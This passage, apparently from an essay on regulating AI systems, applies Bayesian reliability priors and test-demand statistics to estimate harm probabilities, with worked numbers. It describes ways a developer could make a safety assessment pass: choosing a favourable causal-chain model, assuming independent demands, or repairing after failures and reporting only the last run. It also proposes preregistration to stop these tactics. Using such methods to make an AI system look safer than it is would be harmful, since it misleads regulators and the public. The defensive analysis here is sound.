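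For an analyst with no usable prior information, the handbook's default is the Jeffreys prior. If the analyst knows a reasonable average but nothing else, the handbook offers the *constrained noninformative prior*. This combines two of the formal rules by maximizing entropy with the Jeffreys prior as the base measure and the average as the constraint. If the average failure rate is μ, the prior on the rate λ is proportional to

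λ^(−1/2) e^(−λ/(2μ))

For small probabilities, the same form works for failures on demand, and the mean after n demands without failure is approximately (1/2)/(n + 1/(2μ)). These defaults give the following results for the running case.

| Average harm probability assumed before the test | Mean after 10,000 harmless demands |
|---|---|
| None (Jeffreys prior) | 50 in a million |
| 100 in a million | 33 in a million |
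| 10 in a million | 8.3 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 0.98 in a million |

The system passes only if the assumed average is already almost within the limit. The convention fixes only the shape of the prior, so the average must come from another source.

For ordinary nuclear components, the average can come from the records of similar pumps, valves and generators. Many of these components also fail often enough that the prior matters little. If a pump fails on 3 of 1,000 demands, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 0.35% and the uniform prior gives 0.40%, so analysts lose little by agreeing on either. A developer of a new AI system would have to show that earlier systems resemble it closely enough to supply an average.

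### Choosing a model to pass

Berger concedes that modelling choices typically affect the answer much more than the choice of prior. He leaves them out of the debate, partly by tradition and partly because people regard models as testable. But if a regulator fixes only the prior, an applicant can look for a model that passes. For instance, giving every stage of a causal chain its own Jeffreys prior reduced the mean harm probability from 50 to 0.78 in a million.

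The assumption that demands are independent gives the applicant another opportunity. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that this assumption can make assessments extremely optimistic. In their model, one failure can make another more likely on the next demand. Suppose a system causes harm on an average of one in a thousand demands. If the demands are independent, it has a 0.005% probability of handling 10,000 of them without harm. If each harm has a 99% probability of being followed by another, the harms come in long, rare runs, and that probability rises to 90%.

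An applicant could also repair the system after each harm, restart the test and report only the last run. Suppose θ is one in ten thousand and the repairs achieve nothing. Each run of 10,000 demands then has a 37% probability of producing no harm, so the probability of at least one harm-free run in five is 90%. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more conservative to keep the old results, including the failure, and assume the repair made no difference.

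A regulator could require applicants to register the model, the test plan and the treatment of repairs before testing starts. This would stop them from hiding failed runs, or from trying several models on the results and reporting the most favourable. It would also stop them from adjusting a prior until the answer "looks nice", which Berger regards as perhaps the most questionable practice.

Registration does much less to stop an applicant from choosing a favourable model at the start. A developer who expects a clean record can calculate the result under every model before the first demand, and then register one that would pass, such as the seven-stage chain. To prevent this, the regulator has to choose the model for a whole class of systems, including what counts as a demand, what counts as harm and how many stages the analysis may use.

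A common model will not suit every system. A developer who has built several independent safeguards would get no credit for them under a one-stage model, and would reasonably ask for an exception. The regulator could grant one only for safeguards that the developer has tested separately.

A model chosen in advance can still be wrong. If harms cluster and the regulator's model treats demands as independent, every applicant will make the same mistake. To account for this doubt, Salako and Zhao have the assessor state how confident she is that successive results are correlated, then find the worst case consistent with that confidence. A run of 10,000 harmless demands does little to help her choose this confidence level, because harms that come in rare clusters would usually produce the same record.
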